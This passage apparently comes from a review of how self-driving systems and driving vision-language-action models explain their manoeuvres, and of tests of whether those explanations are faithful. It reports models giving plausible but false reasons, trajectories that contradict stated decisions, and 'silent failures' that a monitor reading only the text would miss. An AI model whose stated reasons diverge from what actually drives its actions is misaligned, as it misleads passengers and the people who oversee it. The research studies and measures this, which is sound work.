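For the lane change, DeepSeek-R1's output described two such tests. The ego vehicle stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 did not make its manoeuvre, and it had no need to avoid anything when vehicle 1 was absent. These tests resemble the removal and altered-motion tests described earlier, except that the language model selects which to run. Most models stopped after about five rounds, so selecting tests this way could greatly reduce computing in a scene with 30 objects.

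However, the model may choose the wrong tests. DeepSeek-V3 rarely used "remove" and "whatif", and its explanations scored lower for correctness than those of the other models using AXIS. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its explanation on that result alone, although it mostly recovered in the next round.

### How much AXIS helped

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five of the scenarios involve normal driving, including the lane change. In two, another vehicle behaves irrationally, and in three, a vehicle is hidden from view. The main baseline was the same language model, given the initial description of the scene but no simulator.

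Another language model, Claude 3.5, did all the scoring. It compared each explanation with an expert's description of the scenario and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the ego vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing each from four options. The table shows the results without and with AXIS.

| Model | Correctness | Right goal | Right manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
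| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model and that goal prediction improved by at least 23% for four of them. DeepSeek-R1's correctness scores work out to a gain slightly below 7.7%. These are relative gains on a small test. For GPT-4.1, the 23% is a rise from 13 right answers to 16. Claude chose the right goal 56% of the time with no explanation, so the explanations written without a simulator were practically useless for this task. AXIS helped with goals, but predictions of the next manoeuvre got worse for three of the five models.

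The comparison also favours AXIS because Gyevnár and colleagues scored its best explanation from all the rounds, whereas the baseline had only one attempt. Averaging over all the rounds avoids this problem and gives mixed results. In the lane-change scenario, correctness rose for all five models, with GPT-4.1 going from 2.33 to 3.78. In the scenario where the ego vehicle merges into a queue, correctness fell for three models, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 3.33 to 2.17. The team had also used three of the ten scenarios, including the lane change, to decide how to describe scenes to the models.

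Using a language model as the judge makes the scores harder to trust. Claude often gave low ratings for satisfaction and completeness because an explanation left out exact times and distances, although the models had instructions not to include raw data. Gyevnár and colleagues think people may find such details superfluous, and they plan a study with human participants. One of the printed expert descriptions also gives the wrong direction for the ego vehicle's movement, left instead of right, so Claude had a reason to mark down correct answers.

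A high correctness score means that an explanation agrees with the expert's account, but it may still give a cause or purpose that was not the planner's. In the published excerpts about the lane change, four of the five models wrote that the car moved to avoid vehicle 1 or a possible "conflict" with it. CEMA's analysis of this scenario found that the car changed lanes mainly to save time. "Conflict" could conceivably mean a delay, but most passengers would probably think the car had avoided a crash.

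### Making every claim cite an object

Making a model cite its evidence is one way to control what it writes. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit rules to answer questions about the road and recommend actions.

Fixed rules first merge the detections from the cameras, lidar and radar into one list. Each entry gives an object's identifier, such as "Veh_12", its type, position and speed, and the sensors that detected it. The language model reads the list, ranks the risks, and drafts a recommendation with reasons. Every factual claim must cite the identifier of an object in the list. The model then checks the draft against the list and revises it if necessary. If the draft still fails after a set number of rounds, the system halves the stated confidence and marks the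 answer as unverified.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the answers mentioned objects that did not exist, averaged over two sets of driving questions.

| Version | Non-existent objects |
|---|---|
| Raw detections, ordinary reasoning | 42.8% |
| Merged list, ordinary reasoning | 18.6% |
| Raw detections, staged reasoning with citations and checking | 16.9% |
| Merged list, staged reasoning with citations, no checking | 10.7% |
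| Full system | 8.0% |

The final check therefore reduces the rate by 2.7 percentage points. The effect of the citations is less clear because they are part of the staged reasoning, and Liu and colleagues did not test them separately. Tidying the list also matters a great deal and needs no language model.

Citations improve grounding more than faithfulness. The false explanation about the parked car would pass the check, because that car would have an identifier too. To reject that explanation, the system would have to require evidence from the planner, such as a removal score, for each stated cause. The check would also accept a reference to a pedestrian that perception had wrongly added to the list.

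### Deciding when to speak

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a system that uses three language models. The first interprets a passenger's request to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. The second decides whether the car should give an explanation, because explaining every small change of speed would soon become annoying. The third writes the explanation.

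The second model receives the passenger's latest confirmed request, the car's current action and the text summary of the scene. The summary covers the car's speed, the speed limit, the type of area, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the next traffic light and the next pedestrian crossing. The model is instructed to explain the action only if it clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason. For example, if the passenger has asked to go faster and the car slows for a red light, the model should explain why the car is slowing.

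This rule is reasonable for ordinary driving. But if the car brakes hard and the summary contains no hazard, there is no clear safety reason, so the instructions require silence just when a passenger would probably want an explanation most.

The third model looks for the most safety-relevant factor nearby and explains it in a reassuring tone. It has no information about why the driving network chose the action. In one published example, the explanation given to the passenger is that the car is accelerating to merge smoothly with the traffic ahead. The car could not have been merging, because the simulated road has only one lane in each direction and the network controls only speed. The driving network takes only eight numbers as input, so it would be easy to change one, such as the colour of the traffic light, and see whether the car still slowed down.

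The evaluation was entirely in simulation. The first model interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly and mistook one request to stop for a request to drive more carefully. The paper assesses the other two models only through examples, so it doesn't report how often the car spoke unnecessarily or failed to speak when it should have. It acknowledges that explaining minor speed changes added little.

### When the inputs are right and the explanation is wrong

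Even a complete and accurate record of a decision would not guarantee that a language model explains it accurately. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the correct Shapley values for the three most important factors in decisions such as refusing a loan. The models still made plausible but false statements, and certain values in a person's profile tended to trigger them.

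The prompts also stated that the decision had not used protected attributes such as sex or race. Even so, when a prompt disclosed a person's attributes, the models explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that withholding the attributes removed most of this effect. If driving explanations work the same way, a detail that played no part in the decision could change the explanation just by being in the prompt. Leaving the parked car out of the prompt would then be safer than telling the model that it didn't matter.

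A language model can still invent causes when the prompt is shorter. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze found that GPT-3.5 named features that were not in the table it was given in two of their 42 cases. However, when the table did not give the number of cars, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered that they could not count them.

He and Martens designed their checker to catch errors of order and direction. A language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each factor from the text, and an ordinary program compares them with the original table. In one text about a student, the checker found a wrong value, a reversed effect and two factors in the wrong order. The comparison is reliable as long as the extraction is correct. But the checker does not check the scores themselves, so it would not detect a redundant cause with a removal score of zero.

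Different errors therefore need different checks. The examples in the table all come from the lane-change scene.

| Error | Example | How to prevent or catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The object does not exist | "There was a cyclist ahead" | Look up its identifier in the object list |
| The object is real but had no influence | "I gave the parked car more room" | Leave it out of the prompt, and require a planner score for every cause |
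| The order or direction is wrong | "I moved left mainly because of the van" | Compare the stated ranks and directions with the scores |
| The main object is missing | "I moved left because the lane was clear" | Require the object with the highest score |
| The purpose is wrong | "I moved left to avoid a crash" | Compare it with the planner's rewards |
| The manoeuvre is wrong | "I'm staying behind the car ahead" | Compare it with the planned trajectory |

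SimpleNLG avoids all these errors if its input is correct, so it may be best to use a language model mainly at the start. The model could interpret the passenger's question and choose which tests to run, as in AXIS, and a fixed sentence builder could then report the results. If no template fits the question, the language model could write the answer and a program could check it. If the answer still failed the check after a revision or two, the car could instead give a plain sentence about the highest-scoring object.

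## Models that write a reason and a trajectory together

In the systems described so far, the explanation comes from a program separate from the network or planner that drives the car. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect the two. They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the driving system's internal state and represents a causal link between what the system saw and what it did, and a rationalisation if it only justifies the behaviour afterwards. They argue that either kind can help people accept the car, but that a rationalisation is less useful for understanding what causes the car's behaviour.

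### Looking where the controller looks

Kim and colleagues' controller is a neural network that divides each dashcam image into a grid of 240 regions, gives every region an attention weight, and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. A second network writes a sentence of the form "action, because reason". They trained the controller first and then froze it, so the sentences had no effect on the driving. They built three versions of the text network:

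- The strongly aligned version receives the image only as the controller's attention has weighted it.
- The weakly aligned version has its own attention weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
- The rationalising version has its own attention weights and no penalty.

All three also receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in XAVI's ranking, but here it compares the controller's attention weights with the text network's. Suppose the controller gives vehicle 1 a weight of 0.8 and the parked car 0.2. The penalty is 0 if the text network uses the same weights and 0.83 (using natural logarithms) if it reverses them, so training pushes the text network to write about vehicle 1.

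The training sentences came from BDD-X, a dataset that Zadeh and colleagues later searched for sentence patterns. It contains 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, more than 77 hours in total, with over 26,000 actions. Online workers who knew US driving rules wrote the sentences while imagining that they were driving instructors. They could pause the video and skip backwards or forwards, and they entered the action and the reason in separate boxes. They were explaining other people's driving, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are themselves rationalisations. Nobody could supply the controller's real reasons, so only the attention link connected the text to the controller.

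A reason can also sound right when it is based on little information about the scene. When two workers described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 2.01 on CIDEr, a measure of text similarity. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 1.37. A text network given only the fact that the car is stopping can often predict what a person would write.

Three judges assessed explanations of 250 video clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two judges accepted it. The weakly aligned version scored 66.0%, the rationalising version 64.0% and the strongly aligned version 62.4%. The top two differ by only five clips, and the strongly aligned version, which is the most closely connected to the controller, came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could appear, such as a stop sign,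 and that this makes it harder for the text network to explain the manoeuvre correctly. The judges could not see inside the controller, so they were rating how plausible the explanations were.

Alignment did help in some scenes. In one, the controller attended to the car in front, and the aligned versions' explanations included that car's slow speed, while the rationalising version's explanation was that the ego vehicle was turning right. But the debate about attention showed that a large attention weight doesn't guarantee influence, and Kim and colleagues accept that some highlighted regions may not have affected the controller. The two networks could also attend to the same car but respond to different features of it.

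### The reason comes first

A driving VLA model writes its reason before it produces a trajectory, so the text can at least potentially affect the driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes this as two steps, which together give

p(text, trajectory | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(trajectory | text, scene)

Here "scene" means the camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions. The model first writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, then generates a trajectory from the text and the scene.

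Because the last term also includes the scene, information can pass from the images to the trajectory without going through the text. Suppose the model writes that it is moving left because the car ahead is slowing, and the probability of a trajectory to the left is then 0.95. If someone replaced this text with "staying in lane because the road is clear", then under this formula the probability could fall to 0.10, which would mean the text had a large effect, or only to 0.93, because the images still show vehicle 1 in the way. In the second case, the original reason would still sound right because it came from the same images as the trajectory, but it would have had almost no effect on the decision.

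A designer could close this route by generating the trajectory from the text alone, but the car would probably drive badly. A sentence such as "The car ahead is slowing" contains no distances or speeds, and one that included everything the planner needs would be too long for a passenger.

Ordinary training doesn't force the model to use the text either. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the Alpamayo family of driving VLA models, describes training on recorded scenes that each come with a reason and a trajectory. The model learns to make both more probable, by increasing

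log p(reason | scene) + log p(trajectory | reason, scene)

It can do well on both terms by learning to write suitable reasons and, largely separately, to produce suitable trajectories.

### Four routes from text to motion

AutoVLA connects its reasoning to its trajectory most directly. It writes a structured chain of reasoning and then action tokens, which represent movements from a fixed list. It generates these tokens just as it generates words, so each one can depend on the images, all of the text and the earlier action tokens.

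In Alpamayo, a vision-language model writes a single sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the trajectory by a method related to diffusion. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, refines them in five or ten steps, and converts them into positions over the next 6.4 seconds. At every step it can read the numbers that the larger network stored while processing the images, the car's past motion and the sentence. The sentence can therefore affect the whole trajectory, but the action expert has equal access to the information from the images.

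During training, Alpamayo's larger network also learns to write trajectories as tokens, much as AutoVLA does. The car doesn't use these tokens when it drives, because generating them would take 222 milliseconds, compared with about 9 for the action expert. Any connection the larger network learns between its sentences and its trajectory tokens therefore has to carry over to the action expert to affect the driving. Writing the sentence takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds, which is a practical reason to keep it short.

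In *ORION*, a language model answers questions about the scene and then produces a special planning token. The planner receives only the list of numbers behind this token and never reads the words. The steps are

planning token ~ p(token | scene, history, question, answer)

trajectory ~ p(trajectory | token)

The planner gets all its information through the token. The token can include details taken directly from the images, even of an object the answer never mentions. The answer affects the motion only if the language model encodes some of the answer's content in the token.

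OmniDrive is harder to classify because two papers describe it differently. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* reports that its trajectory comes from a planning head, a separate output of the network, which does not receive the reasoning. In that case, changing the words could not change the motion, though the two may still agree because they come from the same scene. *ORION* describes OmniDrive as writing its trajectory as text, which would mean that earlier words could affect it. The papers may be describing different versions.

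| Design | What the trajectory depends on | What the text can influence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Images, text and earlier action tokens | The whole trajectory |
| Alpamayo | Stored information about the images, past motion and text | The whole trajectory |
| ORION | One planning token | Only what the token takes from the text |
| OmniDrive, with a separate planning head | The scene, without the reasoning | Nothing |

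The table shows only what is possible. Whether AutoVLA's text really changes its trajectories is a matter for experiment.

### Where the training reasons come from

A model needs many examples to learn to write reasons. Developers usually get these by showing people or a large AI model recorded drives, including what the car did next, and asking why it did that, as in *ORION*.

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises several older datasets made in this way. Some of their reasons are vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others mention sunny weather or a wide road, which explain very little, or cite events from later in the video that the car could not yet have seen. NVIDIA's own dataset has 700,000 video segments and follows stricter rules:

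1. Choose a moment just before the manoeuvre. For a lane change, this is half a second before the car starts to leave the centre of its lane.
2. List the possible causes, using only the previous two seconds.
3. Watch the next six seconds and pick the car's decision from a fixed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering.
4. Write a sentence that links the decision to the causes from step 2 that led to it.

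People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. GPT-5 also received the recorded trajectory, ranked the causes by importance and kept only those it classified as having directly influenced the decision.

In the lane-change scene, the label would probably be "The ego vehicle changes lane to the left because the car ahead is slowing." It would omit the van, since the van was not a reason to move left.

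Some of the rules are conventions. If the car stops in a queue at a red light, the label should name the stopped car in front and not the light. Omeiza and colleagues' program names the light instead. Both answers are reasonable, but a model trained on NVIDIA's labels will tend to name the car in front, even if the light had more effect on its trajectory.

The rules stop labellers from citing future events, but the labellers still choose a reason to fit what happened next. If the recorded driver moved left out of habit just as vehicle 1 began to slow, the labeller would very likely give vehicle 1 as the cause.

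NVIDIA checked the labels by asking GPT-5 true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, such as whether the stated cause and effect were valid. GPT-5's answers agreed with human evaluators' 92% of the time. The structured reasons scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on cause and effect. This is good evidence that the labels make sense, but not that they are faithful to the model that learns from them, because that model did not make the recorded decisions.

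Training on the labels does encourage the model to use part of its text. The images may not show whether the recorded car went round vehicle 1 or waited behind it, but the labelled sentence does. During training, the model can therefore predict the trajectory better by using "change lane to the left". The phrase "because the car ahead is slowing" helps less, since the images already show this. A model could thus learn to follow the manoeuvre in its sentence and ignore the cause, in which case changing the cause to "because of the parked car" would not change the trajectory.

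The driving results are consistent with this but don't prove it. NVIDIA trained versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on trajectories alone, on trajectories with short action labels such as "steer left", and on trajectories with full reasons. Each version predicted six trajectories per scene, and its score was the displacement error of the trajectory closest to the recorded one.

| Training data | Error in ordinary scenes | Error in difficult scenes |
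|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| With action labels | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| With full reasons | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Action labels alone, without reasons, gave about half of the improvement in difficult scenes. The full reasons clearly helped further, but they may have done so by teaching the network which features of a scene matter, rather than because it uses each sentence as it drives. In 75 simulated scenarios, a model trained with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for one trained without them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

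The newest model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, can write labels itself. By default it takes the car's future trajectory as input. If there is no recording of what happened next, NVIDIA suggests having the model predict a trajectory and then treating that prediction as the observed motion. The model then explains a trajectory it has already chosen, instead of writing the reason first. Kim and colleagues would call this explanation a rationalisation, and a passenger could not tell it apart from a reason written before the trajectory.

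### Which models had reinforcement learning

*Alpamayo-R1* describes three stages of training. The model first learns to produce trajectories and then to imitate the labelled reasons and trajectories together. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it generates several answers for each scene and learns from their scores, which reflect how well the reason matches the label, whether the reason and trajectory agree, and how good the trajectory is. The reported gains from this stage are for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the larger models that NVIDIA released were trained differently.

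| Model | Date | Parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental model in the paper | November 2025 | 0.5 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 1, originally called Alpamayo-R1 | December 2025 | 10 billion | No |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes |

According to the code page for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the released model did not go through the last stage, so tests of it do not evaluate the complete method in the paper that shares its original name. The model card for the next version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists improvements of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in the agreement between reason and trajectory, but these figures are for the small model. The card still contains an editing note about updating them for the 10-billion-parameter model.

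Alpamayo 1.5 drives better than Alpamayo 1. On 937 difficult samples, its error was 1.11 metres, compared with the 1.22 metres that NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) gives for the earlier model. Alpamayo 1.5 added reinforcement learning, but it also has a newer vision-language model and, according to the two model cards, learned from three million reasons instead of 700,000. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) gives three million for both. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* treats the two models as differing only in their final training, but any differences it finds between them may have other causes.

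NVIDIA intends these released models to run in data centres rather than in passengers' cars. They are "teachers" that carmakers can train smaller models to copy. A smaller model could copy the teacher's sentences and trajectories well without copying whatever connection the teacher had between them, so the model in the car would need its own tests.

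## Testing whether the stated reason produced the manoeuvre

Developers usually score a driving VLA model's text and trajectory separately, comparing the text with a reference answer and the trajectory with the one a human driver took. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), for example, tests only the text of ten driving VLA models, using two language models to grade the reasoning in their answers to causal questions about road scenes. A model that scores well on both text and trajectory might still not use its text to drive, because it can learn to produce the two separately.

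To look for a connection, researchers have to change one thing and see what else changes, or compare the two outputs with each other.

| Question | Test | How a model could pass with an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the motion depend on the text? | Rewrite the text, keep the images, and see whether the trajectory changes | The trajectory reacts to unusual wording, not to meaning |
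| Does the text follow the scene? | Change the images and see whether the text changes | The text describes the scene correctly, but something else determines the trajectory |
| Do the text and the motion agree? | Compare the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory | Both come from the same images by separate routes |

### Rewriting the text

A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, asks all three questions in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling*, published in October 2026. The study covers AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Each model first writes its own reasoning. The team then edits the text and has the model generate a trajectory from the edited text and the original images. There are five edits:

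- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as full stops.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene, so that slowing for speed bumps might become accelerating to keep up with the car ahead.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, so that a nudge to the left becomes a nudge to the right.
- **Negate** uses a template to deny the decision. If the model wrote that it would stop for a pedestrian, the new text says that the path is clear.

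A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The team therefore also paraphrases each text and subtracts the response to the paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the displacement error between the two trajectories. If a mistake moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. To compare models, the team divides this by the displacement that results from blanking the model's cameras, which is between 2.4 and 3.3 metres.

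The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset of road scenes with written annotations, and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera response.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
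| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does, by an average of 15.65% compared with 3.26%. For ORION, introducing a mistake into the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Every part of AutoVLA's trajectory can depend on its text, but the text's meaning evidently has little influence. Deleting the text may have such a large effect because the model never had to drive without it in training.

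Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text has almost no effect, while all three changes to the text's meaning have a clear effect. Alpamayo 1 responds strongly only to mistakes in the text. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but other things also changed between the two models.

The KAIST team considers even Alpamayo 1.5's connection weak, because its largest effect is only 19.46% of the camera response. But this is a very demanding comparison, since a car with blank cameras has no view of the road. In absolute terms, a mistake moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane and enough for a passenger to notice.

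The edits also replaced different amounts of text. They covered Alpamayo's whole sentence but only the justification that follows ORION's recommended action. If the recommendation stayed in place, ORION's planner still had access to the old decision, which could partly explain the small effects.

More importantly for a passenger, none of the edits changes the cause while keeping the manoeuvre. A model that followed only the manoeuvre in its sentence and ignored the cause would therefore still pass these tests as sensitive to meaning.

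### Whether the trajectory changes in the right direction

The KAIST results give the size of the displacement but not its direction, so they don't show whether a car told to brake actually brakes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber tested this with the CARLA simulator. They put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road and replaced its text with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car. The distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.39 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they used the false sentence about a stationary car at every step of a simulated drive, after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position.

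The text affects ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. Text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made ORION plan to travel about 0.2 metres further in three seconds. With the pedestrian text at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s. Nguyen and colleagues found that one of ORION's own texts shortened the planned distance by 0.43 metres, although that text recommended keeping the same speed. Shuffling its words at random left the effect almost unchanged, at 0.42 metres, and replacing them with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, nearly doubled the effect.

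This agrees with the KAIST results and shows why a change in the trajectory does not by itself establish that the model uses its stated reason. The sizes of the Alpamayo effects are less certain. Alpamayo was trained on real roads, so CARLA's artificial images probably make its vision less reliable and its text more influential. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits.

The influence of the text also varied with the scene. With real obstacles on the simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped when it wrote its own text. When the researchers inserted text saying that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The same text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override vision when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it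 is obvious. They also warn that if the text really controls the car, an error in it can cause a crash.

Vehicle 1 is easy to see, so in the lane-change scene the text might have little effect even on Alpamayo 1.5. "Because the car ahead is slowing" would still name the right cause if the images of vehicle 1 led separately to the sentence and to the lane change. Editing the text tests only whether the sentence influenced the manoeuvre. To find out whether vehicle 1 did, which is what the passenger wants to know, researchers have to change the scene.

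### Changing the scene

The KAIST team tested AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models by erasing the object cited in each model's explanation. They used an image-editing program called ObjectClear to remove the object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view. Five people rated ObjectClear's edits 4.61 out of 5 on average, well above those of two alternatives. The team checked the edited images manually and kept 425 cases across the three models.

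None of the new texts described the erased object as still present. This is good evidence of grounding, at least for the objects that the models named. But the new trajectory did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. If the truck had been the reason for the original trajectory, erasing it should have changed the trajectory, unless the other vehicle was a sufficient reason for the same motion.

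The study gives examples of this failure but no rate, so it is unclear how common the failure is. It also doesn't compare erasing the named object with erasing a nearby object that the explanation left out. That comparison would show whether the named object affected the trajectory more, as the explanation implies.

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) changed the images more crudely, by blurring Alpamayo 1's front camera images and covering a tenth of the picture. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 221 of 265 runs, which they class as faithful. In 38 runs (14.3%), the trajectory changed but the text did not. They call these silent failures because anyone monitoring only the text would miss the change in behaviour.

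Either label can be wrong. Blurring can change both the text and the trajectory even if they are unconnected, so a change in both does not show that either depends on the other. Even without blurring, the text changed in 88 of 100 clips when only the random seed was changed. Conversely, if the trajectory changes slightly and the text does not, a reason such as "keep distance to the car ahead" could still be accurate.

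Mayumu and colleagues also report that the text failed to mention a pedestrian in 94 of 282 runs. They counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, so many of these people may have been on the pavement, where they had no influence on the car. A good explanation would leave such people out.

Their formal definition of faithfulness requires that the text give no further information about the trajectory once the scene is known. A planner that completely ignored the text would meet this condition but fail any test that involved editing the text. Researchers therefore don't always mean the same thing by "faithful".

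### Left, right and the shape of the road

A simpler check is whether the car moves in the direction described in its text. The KAIST team took the unedited outputs whose text described an upcoming move to the left or right, and checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
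| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

Both Alpamayo models perform at about chance level. The median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories are 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM. ORION is excluded because too few of its outputs specify a direction.

These figures look damning, but the endpoint is a poor measure of a small nudge. On a bend of radius R, a car that stays in its lane for a distance s ends up to one side of its original heading by about

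s² / 2R

Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. At 10 m/s the car covers 64 metres in that time, and on a bend with a radius of one kilometre, which looks almost straight, it ends about 2 metres to one side of its original heading. If the road bends this gently to the right and the car nudges one metre to the left to pass a parked van, it ends roughly a metre to the right of that heading, so the test would count this as a contradiction. The car may also have passed the van and returned to the centre of its lane before the 6.4 seconds are up, in which case the endpoint doesn't show the nudge.

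AutoVLA's separation of 7 metres suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good measure. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so when it is told to turn left, its text and trajectory can agree because both follow the instruction. The comparison with Alpamayo may therefore reflect differences in the manoeuvres more than differences between the models.

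Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and first set aside 50 with unreliable texts, most of which misdescribed the scene. The trajectory matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100. That rate is far better than 71 of 155, but the 100 outputs include easier statements, such as keeping to the lane or following the car ahead.

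Four language models also checked for mismatches between text and trajectory. Given only raw coordinates, they achieved F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. Adding the car's position relative to its lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82, so the shape of the road clearly affects the measurement. It doesn't explain every mismatch, since people who could see the road still found 26. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched the text. Only 16 of 42 texts about lane changes were reliable, compared with 40 of 52 about following another vehicle.

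Mayumu and colleagues report that every nudge Alpamayo 1 stated matched the motion. The KAIST figure for the same model, also on PhysicalAI-AV recordings, is 48.8%. Mayumu and colleagues give their rules for stopping, slowing and turning but not for nudging, so their 100% may reflect a lenient rule.

A fairer test would measure sideways movement from the centre of the lane while the car passes the obstacle. Another would run the same scene twice, once with "nudge left" in the text and once with "nudge right". The road is identical in both runs, so its curve cancels out. Some of the KAIST team's mistake edits already provide such pairs, but the published results give only the distance between the trajectories, not which one is further left.

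### Agreement about speed

Speed should be easier to check because it doesn't depend on the shape of the road, but timing still complicates the check. Mayumu and colleagues found that only 62.1% of stated stops matched the trajectory, but their rule requires the car to be almost stationary at the end. A car that has just begun to brake for a distant red light would fail, even though it is carrying out the stated stop.

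Nguyen and colleagues used a more generous rule, which accepts any reasonable reading of phrases such as "maintain speed". ORION's text and motion agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% when the autonomous vehicle approached a stopped car. By then the vehicle was often already moving very slowly, while the text still called for slowing down.

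ORION's text agrees with its trajectory better than Alpamayo 1.5's does, but the text edits suggest that ORION's explanations are less faithful, since its planner responds to shuffled words as it does to sentences. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and trajectory agree because both respond to the same images. Alpamayo 1.5's text does influence its motion, but this influence often doesn't show up when the two are simply compared.

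A model that states its decision explicitly can also produce trajectories that contradict it. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) measured this for several driving VLA models. MindDrive uses a stated speed decision to select a trajectory, but the trajectory contradicted that decision in 83.5% of frames. In a separate set of recorded frames, where both outputs could be checked against an expert driver, the text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the trajectory in 13%. When the researchers forced MindDrive to state a different decision, its trajectory matched the new decision in only 27% to 30% of frames. In 86% of frames, all the candidate trajectories amounted to the same decision, which left little to select from.

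Zhang and colleagues had to translate MindDrive's speed descriptions into their own four categories, which may have created some of the contradictions. The translation doesn't easily explain others. For five frames of one simulated scene, MindDrive generated descriptions of the car keeping a slow or moderate speed while its planned trajectory accelerated, and the car then hit a pedestrian.

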